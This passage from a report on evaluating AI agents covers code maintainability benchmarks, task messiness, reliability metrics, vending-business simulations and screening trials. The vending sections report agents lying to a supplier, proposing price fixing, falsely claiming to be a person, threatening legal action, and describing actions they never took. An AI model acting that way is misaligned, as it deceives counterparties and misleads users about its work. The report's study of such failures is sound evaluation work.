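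For the `LOG_WARNING()` patch, the new requirement could be to send all warnings to a log file. That change is quick to make in the maintainer's version but slow or error-prone in Claude's.

A successor can fail because the inherited code is poor or because the new task is hard, so the result of such a test means little without a comparison. The main studies differ in how well they separate these two causes.

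### Months of changes in SWE-CI

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has agents build on their own earlier work. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. Each task pairs a starting version of a project with a target version that its developers reached, on average, 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes) later. The agents have to make the starting version pass the target version's tests.

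Two agents, normally running the same model, work in rounds. The "architect" reads the failing tests and the code, then writes up to five urgent requirements that describe the desired behaviour but not how to implement it. The "programmer" changes the code to meet them, and the benchmark runs the tests again. This repeats for up to 20 rounds. The benchmark's name refers to continuous integration, the practice of merging small changes often and testing each one.

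After each round, the code receives a score called the normalised change. If n is the number of tests it passes now, n₀ the number that passed at the start, and n* the number that pass in the target version:

normalised change = (n − n₀) ÷ (n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀

normalised change = (n − n₀) ÷ n₀ if n is lower

Suppose the starting version passes 100 tests and the target passes 150. Code that passes 120 scores 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4, and code that passes 90 scores −10 ÷ 100 = −0.1. A score of 1 means the agents reached the target, and −1 means they broke everything that had worked. The score depends only on the total number of passing tests, so a round that fixes 30 tests and breaks 10 scores the same as one that fixes 20 and breaks none.

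EvoScore combines the rounds into a weighted average:

EvoScore = (γ¹a₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺaₙ) ÷ (γ¹ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

Here a₁ is the normalised change after the first round, aₙ is the one after the last of N rounds, and γ (gamma) sets how much more the later rounds count. With γ = 1 all rounds count equally. With γ = 2 each round counts twice as much as the one before, because code that is easy to maintain should still be easy to change late in the project. Two invented agents show the effect:

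| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

With γ = 2 the weights are 2, 4 and 8, so agent A scores (0.4 + 2.0 + 3.2) ÷ 14 = 0.40 and agent B scores (1.0 + 2.0 + 1.6) ÷ 14 = 0.33. Agent B makes faster progress but loses much of it in the last round. Agent A scores higher than agent B once γ exceeds about 1.22, so a modest change in the weights can decide which agent comes first.

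The choice of γ also affected real rankings. When Chen and colleagues raised it, models from MiniMax, DeepSeek and OpenAI fell and those from Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose. An evaluator should therefore choose γ before seeing the results, or publish rankings for several values.

EvoScore reflects the agent's ability as well as the maintainability of its code. A very capable agent can score well in late rounds even if its earlier code was untidy, because it can work with untidy code. SWE-CI never gives the same agent the same later task on better code, so it can't measure how much the agent's earlier choices lowered its later scores.

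### Regressions and surface style

Chen and colleagues also report a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which the agents never broke a test that had been passing. It was below 0.25 for most of the 20 models, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 0.5.

This measure is strict when a task takes many rounds. An agent with a 10% chance of breaking something in each round would get through ten rounds without a regression only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The instructions also forbade both agents from running the tests, which programmers normally do before they submit a change. Without results for people working under the same rules, it is hard to say how bad these rates are. The models date from March 2026 or earlier.

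Chen and colleagues compared the models' code with the developers' code on tasks the models had solved. Fifteen of the 20 models scored better than the developers on Pylint, a program that checks conventions such as naming and line length. All 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index, which also reflects how complex the code is. An agent can evidently follow a project's visible conventions and still write code that scores worse on structure.

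The models also changed fewer lines than the developers had. Chen and colleagues interpret the developers' extra lines as an investment in better structure. But the developers' versions contain months of work, some of which the tests may not cover, while the models only had to pass the tests.

### The same tasks in isolation

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 98 milestones from seven projects. Each milestone is a group of related changes with a common purpose. Unlike SWE-CI, the benchmark compares a continuous setting, in which the agent builds each milestone on its own earlier work, with an isolated setting, in which it starts each one from the developers' code.

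The score combines how much of the new functionality works with how little the agent breaks. Leading models scored over 80% on isolated milestones, but the best continuous result was 38%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. In the continuous setting, agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate while regressions accumulated.

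The milestones are the same in both settings, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. However, a single unrepaired bug can make tests fail in one milestone after another, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agents' code was hard to change or just broken.

### One follow-on issue, two versions of the code

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed much of this ambiguity by using only inherited code that worked. Their method, CodeThread, turns a task from an existing benchmark into two steps.

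They first delete the bodies of the functions involved in the task, keeping only their names and inputs, and have an agent rewrite them from a description. They keep the agent's version only if it passes every test the original code passed and still fails the tests for the benchmark's issue. This leaves two working versions of the same code, one by the project's developers and one by the agent.

In the second step, the agent tries to resolve the original issue twice, once from each version. The issue, the model and the tests are the same both times, so any consistent difference should come from the inherited code.

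The table shows the percentage of issues that each model resolved, first on human code and then on agent code. It includes only tasks on which all four models produced a usable first step. FeatBench is a benchmark of new features. The task counts for the other three benchmarks are derived from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
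| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | 71.7 → 66.7 | 62.6 → 61.6 | 65.7 → 62.6 | 74.7 → 68.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | 53.1 → 50.0 | 46.9 → 50.0 | 62.5 → 59.4 | 65.6 → 62.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | 46.3 → 38.6 | 39.0 → 39.8 | 45.2 → 32.0 | 43.6 → 36.7 |
| FeatBench | 16 | 50.0 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 43.8 | 62.5 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 56.2 |

Agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The exceptions were GPT-5 on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, Claude on FeatBench, and MiniMax on FeatBench, where the two results were equal.

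Many of these differences involve very few tasks. Claude's 6.2-point gain on FeatBench is a single task, as is each of the four differences on SWE-bench Multilingual. Patel and colleagues ran each model only once on each version, and an agent can pass or fail the same task by luck. The size of a difference also depends on which tasks are counted. GLM's drop on SWE-bench Multilingual was 3.1 points on the 32 shared tasks but 13.8 points on all 58 for which it had produced a usable first step.

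The pooled results are more convincing. Across all tasks and models, an agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other in 454 cases. In 292 of these (64.3%), it succeeded on the human code. Chance alone should give a roughly even split, and this one is far from even, though the cases aren't fully independent because the same task can appear under several models. Over the roughly 2,500 paired runs, the success rate was about five percentage points higher on human code.

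### Differences that static measures missed

For 405 of the split cases, Patel and colleagues then compared the two versions of the inherited code on four static measures: cyclomatic complexity, a related measure that penalises nesting, the number of statements, and a measure based on the number and variety of symbols. None of them predicted which version would lead to success.

Changes to input validation and error handling did. An invented example shows how such a change can escape notice:

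```python
port = settings["port"]          # developer: a missing port causes an error
port = settings.get("port", 80)  # agent: a missing port becomes 80
```

The two lines have the same complexity and nearly the same length. Both work when the port is present, so both pass a test suite that never leaves it out. Suppose the next task is to show users a helpful message when a setting is missing. The successor can catch the error that the developer's version already raises, but the agent's version raises no error, so the successor has to notice the default value and remove it.

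When the agent's version differed from the developer's in this way, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high (margin of error 1.15 to 2.92). This outcome was also more likely when the successor had added more code to the agent's version than to the developer's, and when the task was easier. These factors explain only a small part of the outcomes.

A language model had labelled the differences in error handling, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 48. A model judge also examined 262 cases in which human code had won and the agent's version behaved differently in some way. It traced the failed test to that difference in only 20.6% of them, so the cause of most failures is still unknown.

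Some of the failures may also be false negatives, because a test may expect the specific error type that the developers' version raises. An agent that inherits code that raises a different but reasonable type of error could then fail even if the code was no harder to change.

### Hard-to-change code or unrepaired bugs

A newer experiment suggests that bugs account for most of the difficulty of later changes. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. The experiment ran five coding systems with two models each, producing 1,996 pairs of attempts.

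Unlike CodeThread, this experiment kept the agents' failed changes in the sequence. The results therefore depend heavily on whether the inherited code still passed the tests from earlier tasks. A negative number in the table means agents did worse on their own code.

| Later tasks | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | −14.0 points |
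| Inherited code fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Inherited code passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |

Agents' solve rate on new tasks was 5.6 points lower when they built on their own work. On the first task of each sequence, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

In about two-thirds of the pairs, the agent's own code already failed tests from an earlier task. Agents almost never repaired it, and only 1.9% of these attempts ended with all the tests passing. In one case, an agent had to add a function that reads a code patch from text. The function lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the program accept text. The agent found its earlier function, copied the faulty approach and failed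 again. The same agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' code.

The disadvantage of working on inherited code almost disappeared when that code had passed the earlier tests. Pan and colleagues also removed the few tasks that an earlier change had already solved or that they couldn't check. On the remaining 619 tasks, agents scored 2.7 points higher on their own code than on inherited code by the stricter measure, with an uncertainty range of −0.5 to +6.1 points.

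This seems to contradict CodeThread, where the agents' code had also passed the earlier tests. The size of the changes may explain part of the difference. The developers' changes in the newer experiment typically affect 17 lines in one file. CodeThread's clearest drops came from SWE-Bench Pro, where the average fix involves five files and about 11 functions, so there is more inherited code to misunderstand. The newer experiment also used newer models. Its result for solving the new task alone has a margin of error that allows a disadvantage of up to 3.8 points, which isn't far below CodeThread's average.

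Passing the earlier tests also doesn't guarantee that a change is sound. In the parse_crontab project, an agent had to make old code work with Python 3. The developer had defined replacements for two outdated names for the whole file, while the agent corrected only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one, but code added later relied on the developer's definitions, and eight of ten tests then failed on the agent's version.

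This is the same weakness as in the `LOG_WARNING()` patch, where one definition would have covered every use. But the case arises partly from replaying history, because a programmer working on the agent's version would probably have noticed that the names didn't exist and written the later code differently.

Pan and colleagues tested whether the size of an agent's earlier changes, their complexity, the number of other parts of the program they affected, or other features predicted when the agent's code would hinder the next task. None did, although there were only 36 such cases. CodeThread and SlopCodeBench also found that the structure of code was a poor predictor of an agent's later success.

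The agents could not see the tests from earlier tasks, so they could not see when they had broken something. Those tests would normally be part of a project's code, and a failure would alert someone. The 14-point loss therefore applies to agents that make a series of changes without this feedback. It is also a reason to rerun the tests from all earlier tasks after every change, which takes far less work than reviewing the structure of the code.

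### When people make the next change

Using agents to make the later changes is convenient because an evaluator can run thousands of attempts. But many users want to know whether a person can take over the work. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett et al., 2025) tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

In the first phase, developers working with or without an AI assistant produced 76 solutions that added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

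| Result of the second phase | Extended AI-assisted code (40 people) | Extended unassisted code (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code run by tests | 70% | 70% |
| Own rating of productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

CodeHealth is a static measure from the company CodeScene, where Borg works. None of the four differences was statistically significant.

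Finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the two kinds of code were equally maintainable. The margin of error for the time difference ranges from 90 minutes faster on AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75. They calculate that this gave the study a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one.

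The measurements were also rough. About half of the participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. CodeHealth and test coverage describe the whole application, most of which existed before the experiment, and this dilutes any difference in the new code. Only 75 of the 225 people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, and the comparison leaves out the rest. If one kind of code made more people give up, these results wouldn't show it.

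### Why the human and agent results can both hold

CodeThread found that AI-written code was harder to change later and *Echoes of AI* did not, but they tested code produced in different ways. In *Echoes of AI*, developers produced the code with assistants such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT between October 2024 and January 2025. Some let the assistant write most of the code, but a developer could still reject or correct a suggestion before submitting the solution. In CodeThread, an autonomous agent wrote the functions, and they were checked only by tests.

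The successors also differed. A person who finds an odd default value may ask why it is there, while the agent in the patch-reading case copied its own faulty code. People may also struggle with code that hardly slows an agent down, such as a function several hundred lines long. A result for one kind of successor therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other.

The human study was also far too small to detect an effect like CodeThread's. If people succeeded 50% of the time on one kind of code and 45% on the other, a trial would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring time instead of success can reduce that number, but only if people work without long interruptions.

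Neither experiment covers a person changing code that an autonomous agent wrote. Patel and colleagues left this case out because they would have needed to recruit many developers, but it is common. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked the code that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 projects. Some of the pull requests were by agents and some by people. People made most of the later changes to the agents' code, regardless of how the researchers counted changes or how long they tracked the code.

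*Who Finishes the Job?* found that the agent that did the original work also made most of the later fixes, but it counted only fixes, while Rahman and colleagues counted every kind of change. An evaluator can check a project's history to see who usually makes the next change and choose the test's successor to match.

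## Testing ongoing processes and messy inputs

The coding benchmarks in the previous section give agents several changes in a row, but each change is finished when it passes its tests. Running a shop or answering a company's email has no such end point. Agents doing this work also have to deal with vague instructions, contradictory records and people who change their minds. Benchmarks usually leave these problems out, so evaluators have to add them to test how agents cope.

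### Scoring tasks for messiness

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, listed 16 factors that they expected to make real work harder than METR's test tasks. These include:

- a limited resource that the agent can waste, such as a fixed number of guesses
- mistakes that the agent can't undo
- surroundings that change even if the agent does nothing
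- scoring rules that the instructions don't fully state
- an implied purpose that the work can miss while meeting every written condition
- no ready-made way to check an answer along the way
- real-time coordination with others.

Two contractors and a researcher marked each of 16 messiness factors as present or absent in METR's software and research tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work.

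Messy tasks also tend to take longer, so Kwa and colleagues compared each task's success rate with the rate its length would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points. If two tasks each take a person an hour, agents would succeed about 24 points less often on one with a messiness score of 6 than on one with a score of 3. This estimate is rough, and the researchers chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, which may exaggerate the effect and make it a poor guide to later models.

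Progress was no slower on the messier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been METR's main result. The two findings are compatible, partly because the messiest half contains many of the longest tasks. The critic has a good case that the headline figures overstate the models' abilities, but the low scores on messy tasks don't show that progress on them is slow. We can also infer little from the trend about work as messy as a research paper, since METR tested nothing like it.

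The mix of tasks also affects METR's time horizons. METR (2026) calls it a major source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, because the kinds of tasks that happen to be common at a given length strongly influence the result.

Messy inputs that confuse people may not confuse a model. In one of METR's tasks, the agent had to find a fact in a folder of documents. Kwa and colleagues replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and removed the report's name from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", but the file was called the "ARA report", so the model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

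*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added to its tests in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results concern judgment rather than messy inputs, and one round of scores can't show how fast that judgment is improving.

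### Ways to add realism

An evaluator can make a task more realistic in several ways, but each makes the result harder to grade or compare. Suppose an agent has to keep an office vending machine stocked.

| Change | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer brief | "Keep people happy", with no list of products | Several answers are reasonable, so grading takes judgment |
| Conflicting documents | A supplier's email promises delivery on Tuesday, but the tracking page says Thursday | The author has to make sure that the agent can resolve the conflict or ask about it |
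| Simulated people | A language model plays a customer who wants a refund | The customer may behave unrealistically, and its replies vary between runs |
| Changing conditions | A supplier raises its prices halfway through | Agents may face different situations, which makes comparison harder |
| Live operation | Employees buy real drinks | Mistakes cost money, a month's test takes a month, and nobody can repeat it exactly |

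FrontierCode's deliberately short briefs are a mild version of the first change. Adding the changes one at a time, as in the experiment with file names, shows which ones the agent struggles with. Scripting the events makes agents easier to compare. If every agent faces the same price rise on day 40, a difference in profit is less likely to come from one agent having an easier year.

### Difficult tasks and unfair ones

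A competent person must be able to work out what a messy task requires, which is the same standard of fairness that applies to FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria. The best way to check this is to have qualified people attempt the task with the same brief, files and tools as the agent.

Kwa and colleagues confirmed that a person had completed each of their tasks at least once. This rules out impossible tasks, but a person can also succeed by guessing what an ambiguous instruction means. Having several people attempt each task is more informative. If people fail because they lack the same fact, or give different but defensible answers, the task writer should fix the task. If some succeed and the others later agree that they overlooked something in the files, the difficulty is worth keeping.

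It is easy to test a task on people who know too much about the project. When METR's contractors tried to fix real issues in its code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One issue took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. On another, a maintainer produced a mergeable fix in 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on one that still needed changes. A maintainer's success therefore doesn't prove that a task is fair to an agent that has never seen the project. The models' success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, and much lower than the maintainers' times would suggest.

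Human failure doesn't prove that a task is unfair either. Some of METR's contractors lacked the necessary expertise or gave up, and the payment scheme encouraged them to abandon hard tasks for ones where they expected to earn more. An evaluator should ask people why they failed before changing the task.

Even tasks that people have completed can have serious flaws. When METR (2026) revised its 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others, usually because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring had an error.

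### Succeeding on every attempt

An agent in continuous use does the same kinds of work again and again, and the user needs it to succeed nearly every time. The usual measure comes from tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers played by a language model. The measure, written pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

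pass^k = pᵏ

An agent with a 90% success rate has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸).

| Success per attempt | All 4 succeed | All 8 succeed | At least 1 of 8 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The last column is relevant to a user who can generate eight drafts and quickly recognise a good one, but a customer asking for a refund needs the agent to get it right the first time.

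Two agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores. Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but A's pass^8 is 43% and B's is 90%. B is also easier to use, because the user can learn which tasks not to give it. An evaluator therefore has to run each task several times, estimate pass^k for that task, and average the results across tasks.

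Each attempt in a benchmark starts from scratch, so it is reasonable to assume that attempts are independent. In a continuing process, a wrong stock count on Monday can cause failures for the rest of the week, so the formula may give a poor estimate of how long an agent will run without failing.

### Consistency, robustness and predictability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three other ways an agent can be unreliable.

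Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when someone repeats the task. The part of it that concerns success or failure is:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the success rate on one task. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 0.64 and agent B scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money on each run.

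Robustness is how well the agent performs when something unimportant changes or a tool breaks. The evaluator rephrases the request, renames some data fields or makes a tool time out, then divides the new success rate by the normal one. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

Predictability is whether the agent's confidence matches its results:

predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

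The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that fails a task loses 0.81 if it said it was 90% sure, but only 0.09 if it said it was 30% sure. A user can check the answers an agent doubts, but has no warning about a mistake the agent was confident in.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. Models from the leading developers had similar scores. The consistency formula may partly explain the small improvement in reliability. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time has improved, but its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Consistency scores therefore need to appear beside success rates. The study dates from February 2026, so it doesn't cover the current models.

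Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from their overall score so that averaging doesn't hide rare disasters. Repeating the same tasks doesn't remove all uncertainty. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), agent rankings vary with the sample of tasks, their difficulty, the judge and the computing environment.

### A simulated vending business

The number of steps is a poor guide to whether an agent can sustain a long process. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which the agent changed something outside its workspace only twice, when it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. The paper instead calls a task long-horizon if its outcome depends on remembering the situation, keeping track of dependencies or recovering from problems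 over many interactions.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates running a vending machine, a job made up of simple steps repeated over a long period. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day to operate the machine. It finds suppliers, orders products by email, sets prices and sends a helper agent to restock the machine. It sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but can keep notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, which includes cash and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

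Each model had five runs. One person, with no experience of the task, did it once through the same tools in five hours.

| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Most failures began with a small misunderstanding. For example, the agent read a delivery date in a supplier's confirmation and tried to restock on the morning of that day, before the goods had arrived. A person would probably have checked again later, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet once decided the business had failed, announced its closure and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of not delivering and threatened legal action with one second's notice. o3-mini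 stopped using its tools correctly and spent about 1,300 messages describing actions it never took.

The delivery problem seems to be a useful difficulty, because the information needed to solve it was available and the person kept the business running. But with only one human run, we can't tell how often people would make the same mistake.

Lack of memory was not the main cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its 30,000-token window had filled. In tests with GPT-4o mini, agents did worse when they could see more of their history.

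Those models are long obsolete. Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and, according to Epoch AI, adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Its score is the average final cash balance across five runs. Andon Labs, which made both versions, calculated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year.

Recent models still seem to be far below the $63,000 estimate. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports an August test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on the same street. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. The estimate is for a machine without such rivals, so the difference isn't purely due to a lack of skill.

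### A real shop in an office

Project Vend tested similar work with real customers. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose products, set prices and talked to employees over Slack, while people from Andon Labs stocked the shelves. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and a different setup.

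| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Main tools | Web search, messages, notes | Also a web browser, customer records and purchase costs in the inventory |
| Organisation | One agent | Also a "CEO" agent and one that designed merchandise |
| Locations | San Francisco | San Francisco, New York and London |
| Result | Lost money | Few loss-making weeks by the end |

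In phase one, Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. An employee offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they made up nearly all its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then began offering them again within days. For a day or so it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

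Phase two went much better in ordinary trade, but employees could still mislead the agents. Claudius and the CEO agent were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported a theft, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. The shop also operated in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters tried to exploit it. Futurism reports that the agent there started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

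The improvement can't be credited to the newer models alone. Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions, and it considers one of the most effective changes to be requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. To find out how much the newer models contributed, Anthropic would have needed to run them at the same time as the old ones, with the same tools and similar customers.

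### What one money figure hides

A final balance is easy to understand and hard to dispute, but it depends on which assets count. Of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini in the original Vending-Bench, only one ended with more cash than the $500 it started with. Much of Sonnet's high net worth was unsold stock. The same runs would have looked far less impressive under Vending-Bench 2, which scores by cash.

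Scoring by balance can also reward giving up. In its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and ended with $476, its starting money minus 12 days of fees. GPT-4o sold 258 items per run but ended with less, $335 on average.

Dishonest conduct can raise a model's score. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. In competition with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. In the August contest, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it. A business owner could be legally liable for such conduct even if the balance was high.

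Tracking a single cause of losses isn't enough. The CEO agent in Project Vend cut discounts by about 80%, but it also tripled refunds and doubled store credit, which probably offset some of the savings.

*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of vending operations, argues that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Other business simulations now trace gains and losses to particular actions or score separate parts of the operation. For a shop, an evaluator could report cash, stock, days without sales, broken promises and legal violations alongside profit.

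### Luck in a single run

Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572 in Vending-Bench, but four of its five runs failed within days without making a sale. None of the five ended below $476, so the successful run can't have ended above $955. An evaluator who ran the model only once would have had an 80% chance of seeing it fail completely and a 20% chance of seeing it run the business competently.

An average of five runs is better but still imprecise. Suppose two models' balances each vary between runs with a standard deviation of $2,000. With five runs each, their averages would need to differ by about $2,900 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Halving that margin takes roughly four times as many runs. In the original benchmark, a run typically used 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours. If more runs are impractical, the evaluator can at least publish every result, including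 the worst.

A test in a live shop produces only one run, and its weeks aren't independent because a bad purchase in March reduces the money available in April. Project Vend is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often problems occur.

### Whether simulated people behave like real ones

The original Vending-Bench uses a formula to simulate customers. GPT-4o estimates each product's normal price, its usual sales and how strongly buyers react to price changes. The simulation then adjusts sales for the price, weekday, season, weather and choice of products, and adds random variation. The simulated customers never haggle, lie or request unusual items such as a tungsten cube, so the simulation couldn't reveal Claudius's most expensive weakness, which was its willingness to give people what they asked for.

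Language models can play customers who argue, but they may be more patient or give clearer information than real people. A simulated customer can also make mistakes, such as forgetting the order number the agent needs, and the benchmark then counts the failure against the agent. Reading a sample of failed conversations helps separate the agent's errors from the simulated customer's.

Real customers can be unusual too. Anthropic's employees knew how language models work and started trying to trick Claudius as soon as they could talk to it. A shop in an ordinary office might have faced fewer tricks and made more money.

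An evaluator can check a simulation by having people from the intended user group play a sample of the same scenarios, then comparing the agents' success rates, ranking and kinds of mistakes with those from the simulation. If simulated and real users produce the same ranking but different success rates, a company can still use the simulation to help choose between agents, but not to estimate how many customers will leave without a refund.

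## Measuring effects after delivery

Every test described so far ends when the work is finished or the simulation stops. To measure an output's effects once people rely on it, an evaluator has to choose an outcome that matters, decide how long to wait for it, and find a comparison group, usually similar work done without AI.

Breast cancer screening illustrates all three choices. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which AI helps detect cancer and decides whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of the two methods between April 2021 and December 2022.

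The immediate outcome is what radiologists find at screening. The later outcome is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
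| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first difference is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.031 according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors. The second is a 12% reduction, based on rates reported by HealthDay (2026). That is about 82 interval cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Together, the rates imply that radiologists found roughly 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without. So they found about 75 more cancers early with AI, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have gone unnoticed until the next screening, and others may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Telling these apart takes longer than two years.

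The later outcome is closer to what patients care about, but it is so rare that a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction. Gommers and colleagues aimed only to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, and they succeeded. Their results came out in January 2026, more than four years after the first women joined, and AI software changes a lot in that time.

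### Three ways to compare

| Design | Comparison | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which people or tasks get AI | People refuse to work without AI, or hold back some of their tasks |
| Before-and-after comparison with a control group | The change among adopters, minus the change among similar non-adopters | Adopters might have changed anyway |
| Records of use | What happened to AI work and human work in ordinary use | The two kinds of work involved different tasks and reviewers |

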